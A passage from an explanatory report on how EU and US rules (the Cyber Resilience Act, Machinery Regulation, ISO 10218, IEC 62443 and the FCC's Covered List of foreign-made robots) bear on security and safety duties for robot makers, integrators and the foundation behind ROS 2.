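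A robot's AI can also be high-risk because of how it is used, for example if it identifies people by their faces. The machinery exception does not cover this case, and the AI Act's own duties apply from 2 December 2027.

### Security duties and shared code

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), the Cyber Resilience Act, covers hardware and software with a digital connection, including many products outside the Machinery Regulation. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026 (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). Most other duties begin on 11 December 2027.

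Under the EU Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), a manufacturer that learns of an exploited flaw has 24 hours to send an early warning, according to TechInformed's *Manufacturers face 24 hour EU cyber reporting deadline from September* (2026). The duty also covers products sold before the Act and products the manufacturer no longer supports. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* (2026) adds that manufacturers do not have to search their old products for such flaws.

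Many of the robot flaws researchers have published would not trigger this duty, because nobody has found evidence of attackers using them. For example, the rule would not have required Shark's maker to report the flaw in its vacuums to the authorities unless attackers had used it.

The rules that begin in December 2027 will require products to have a secure default configuration, with an exception for products tailored to a business customer. A robot maker that ships ROS 2 with an open message bus would need to achieve the same protection another way. It could use SROS2, but a firewall or a closed internal network might also be enough.

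Manufacturers will also have to handle flaws in the components they use, normally for at least five years. Official support for the Jazzy release of ROS 2 ends in May 2029, so a manufacturer that sells a robot running Jazzy in 2028 will have to upgrade it, write its own patches or pay someone else to supply them. Manufacturers that find a flaw in an open-source component must report it to the component's maintainers and share any fix they have written.

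### The foundation behind ROS

The Open Source Robotics Foundation, a US nonprofit, is responsible for ROS. Since 2024 it has run the project through the Open Source Robotics Alliance, in which member companies and individual contributors help govern the software. Project committees make the technical decisions.

The foundation behind ROS appears to fit the Cyber Resilience Act's category of "open-source software steward". The Open Source Security Foundation's *The CRA Stewards One Pager* defines a steward as a legal person, other than a manufacturer, whose purpose includes sustained support for developing specific products. GitHub's *What the EU’s new software legislation means for developers* (2024) notes that the Act's preamble gives certain foundations as examples of stewards.

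An open-source software steward must write a cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and proper handling of flaws, according to Better Regulation's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* (2024). It must also report exploited flaws it learns of, to the extent that it takes part in development. OpenSSF's *Stewards playbook* explains that a steward does not have to certify the software and may not put the CE marking on it. An authority can order a steward to correct a breach of its duties but cannot fine the steward.

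A break-in like the one on the ROS build server in 2019 could now have to be reported, since LF Energy's *CRA Guidance for Linux Foundation Projects* lists a compromised release process as an example of a severe incident. The date when reporting duties begin is less certain for stewards than for manufacturers. Sorena's *FAQ item index* says stewards must report from 11 September 2026 and meet their other duties from 11 December 2027. But the Act applies the earlier date only to the article on manufacturers' reports, so one could argue that stewards don't have to report until December 2027.

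None of these duties would require the foundation to turn SROS2 on by default or add a safety gate. A company that sells middleware, such as RTI with its proprietary Connext product, would instead have a manufacturer's duties for the cybersecurity of what it sells in Europe, but those duties would not require the product to limit a robot's speed.

The Act also allows for voluntary security attestations, which would give manufacturers standard information about an open-source component. In April 2026, Geoff Biggs conveyed the foundation's support in *Joint statement on the value of voluntary security attestations*; it considers them an effective way to give robot builders confidence "without overly burdening contributors". Giacomoni (2026), in *ORC's Joint Statement*, hopes that they could also bring open-source projects long-term funding. A shared safety layer would need funding for its reviews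 and tests.

Customers may push security duties further up the supply chain than the law does. In the ROS forum thread *EU Cybersecurity regulation might make developing open-source software more difficult*, one participant expected companies selling in Europe to require compliance from their contractors, who could charge extra for it. The participant also thought the supply chain would take years to catch up.

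### Standards for makers, integrators and owners

International standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. They still influence design, because a machine that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. European standards bodies have been drafting such a standard, EN 50742, on protecting machinery against corruption.

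ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 sets requirements for the robot's manufacturer, and Part 2 sets requirements for the integrator that combines the robot with tools, sensors and fences. The 2025 revision, which replaced the 2011 edition, states the functional-safety requirements more explicitly and incorporates earlier guidance on robots that work beside people.

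The revision also added cybersecurity clauses, which cover security only where it affects safety. A maker or integrator has to consider whether someone with unauthorised access could create a hazard, for example by changing a speed limit. The standard does not require DDS Security or any other particular middleware feature. Because it covers industrial robots, it is an incomplete guide for a delivery robot or a household humanoid.

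IEC 62443 is a series of standards for the security of industrial control systems, and its parts divide the work among the parties:

| Party | Part of IEC 62443 | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Component supplier | 4-1 and 4-2 | Secure development, and the security functions of each component |
| Integrator | 2-4 and 3-3 | Security services, and the security of the whole system |
| Owner | 2-1 | Running a security programme |

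The series defines four security levels, ranging from protection against accidental misuse at level 1 to protection against skilled attackers with extensive resources at level 4. A middleware supplier could use the component requirements to show that its product checks identities, limits permissions and records security events. The integrator would still have to decide how much protection the finished system needs.

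IEC 62443 warns against security features that interfere with essential functions, including safety. For example, if a robot's permission file expires, the access controls should not block an emergency stop. A safety gate in middleware would also need to let emergency stops through.

An integrator or operator can also take on the manufacturer's legal duties. An integrator that connects several machines so that they work as one has made a new machine under the Machinery Regulation. Nemko's *EU Machinery Regulation* explains that anyone who substantially modifies a machine becomes its manufacturer and has to assess it again.

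Suppose a warehouse replaces its robot's conventional planner with a VLA that the maker did not foresee. This is a substantial modification if it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and if the warehouse then needs either new protective devices that require changes to the safety control system or measures to restore the robot's stability or strength. A well-designed safety controller could keep the change below this threshold, because its limits would still apply to the new policy.

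### The US restriction on foreign-made robots

On 28 July 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment it considers a security risk. New models of listed equipment generally cannot receive the FCC authorisation that most electronic devices need before anyone can import or sell them in the United States. The FCC (2026) acted on a finding by an interagency group convened by the White House. The group warned that outsiders could use such robots for surveillance or take control of them remotely.

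The rule covers mobile ground robots that weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), including any docking station, and have sensors, a network connection and software that controls functions such as movement or perception. According to Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026), this could include warehouse robots, robot vacuums and robot lawnmowers as well as humanoids. Fixed industrial arms, drones, connected cars and certain medical robots are exempt.

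"Foreign-produced" refers to the product's origin, not the company's nationality, so a robot that an American company builds abroad can count as foreign-produced. To avoid that label, a product generally has to be made in the United States, with domestic parts making up more than 65 per cent of its component costs, though the rule on parts is generally waived for goods sold off the shelf. The US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, can approve exceptions, but applicants have to submit a plan for moving production to the United States.

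Models that the FCC has already authorised can stay on sale, and people can keep using robots they own. The FCC says the rule does not affect purchases by the federal government. A temporary waiver lets makers patch the already authorised models until at least 1 January 2029. If the FCC lets the waiver lapse, some robots may still be in use when their makers can no longer freely update them.

This approach does not deal with flaws in shared software. The definition mentions software, including a model's weights, only to establish which machines count as robots. An American-made robot can run ROS 2 with every security feature off and stay off the list, while a foreign-made robot with a certified safety controller and a protected message bus needs an exception to be authorised. An older foreign robot model with a known flaw can remain on sale. Applications for exceptions must state where the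 onboard software comes from and who updates it, so officials could consider security case by case, but the rule sets no technical requirement for a safety gate, a stop function or a log.

A proposal in Congress takes a similar approach to defence procurement. The Guarding Unregulated AI Robots from Deployment Act, or GUARD Act, would stop the Department of Defense from buying humanoid robots produced by foreign adversaries, including China. Cleary Gottlieb's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed it on 22 July 2026 as part of the annual defence bill. When the law firm wrote in August, the proposal was not yet law and could become law only if the final bill retained it.

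### Why the law leaves the choice of layer to the maker

None of these rules requires a control inside robot middleware. The European laws specify what the finished product must achieve, and ISO 10218 does the same for a robot and its installation. A maker could meet the Machinery Regulation without changing ROS 2, by putting its limits in a motion controller, its stop function in a separate circuit and its records on a protected computer.

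Writing the law this way makes sense because safe limits depend on the finished machine. A rule requiring a gate in middleware could also lead makers to overlook policies that reach the motors by another route.

The drawback is that each maker must solve the problem separately, and the organisation best placed to build a common gate has no duty to build one. Makers could jointly pay for one if it made compliance cheaper. A shared format for recording software changes would be a sensible start, because every robot covered by the Machinery Regulation will need these records from January 2027.
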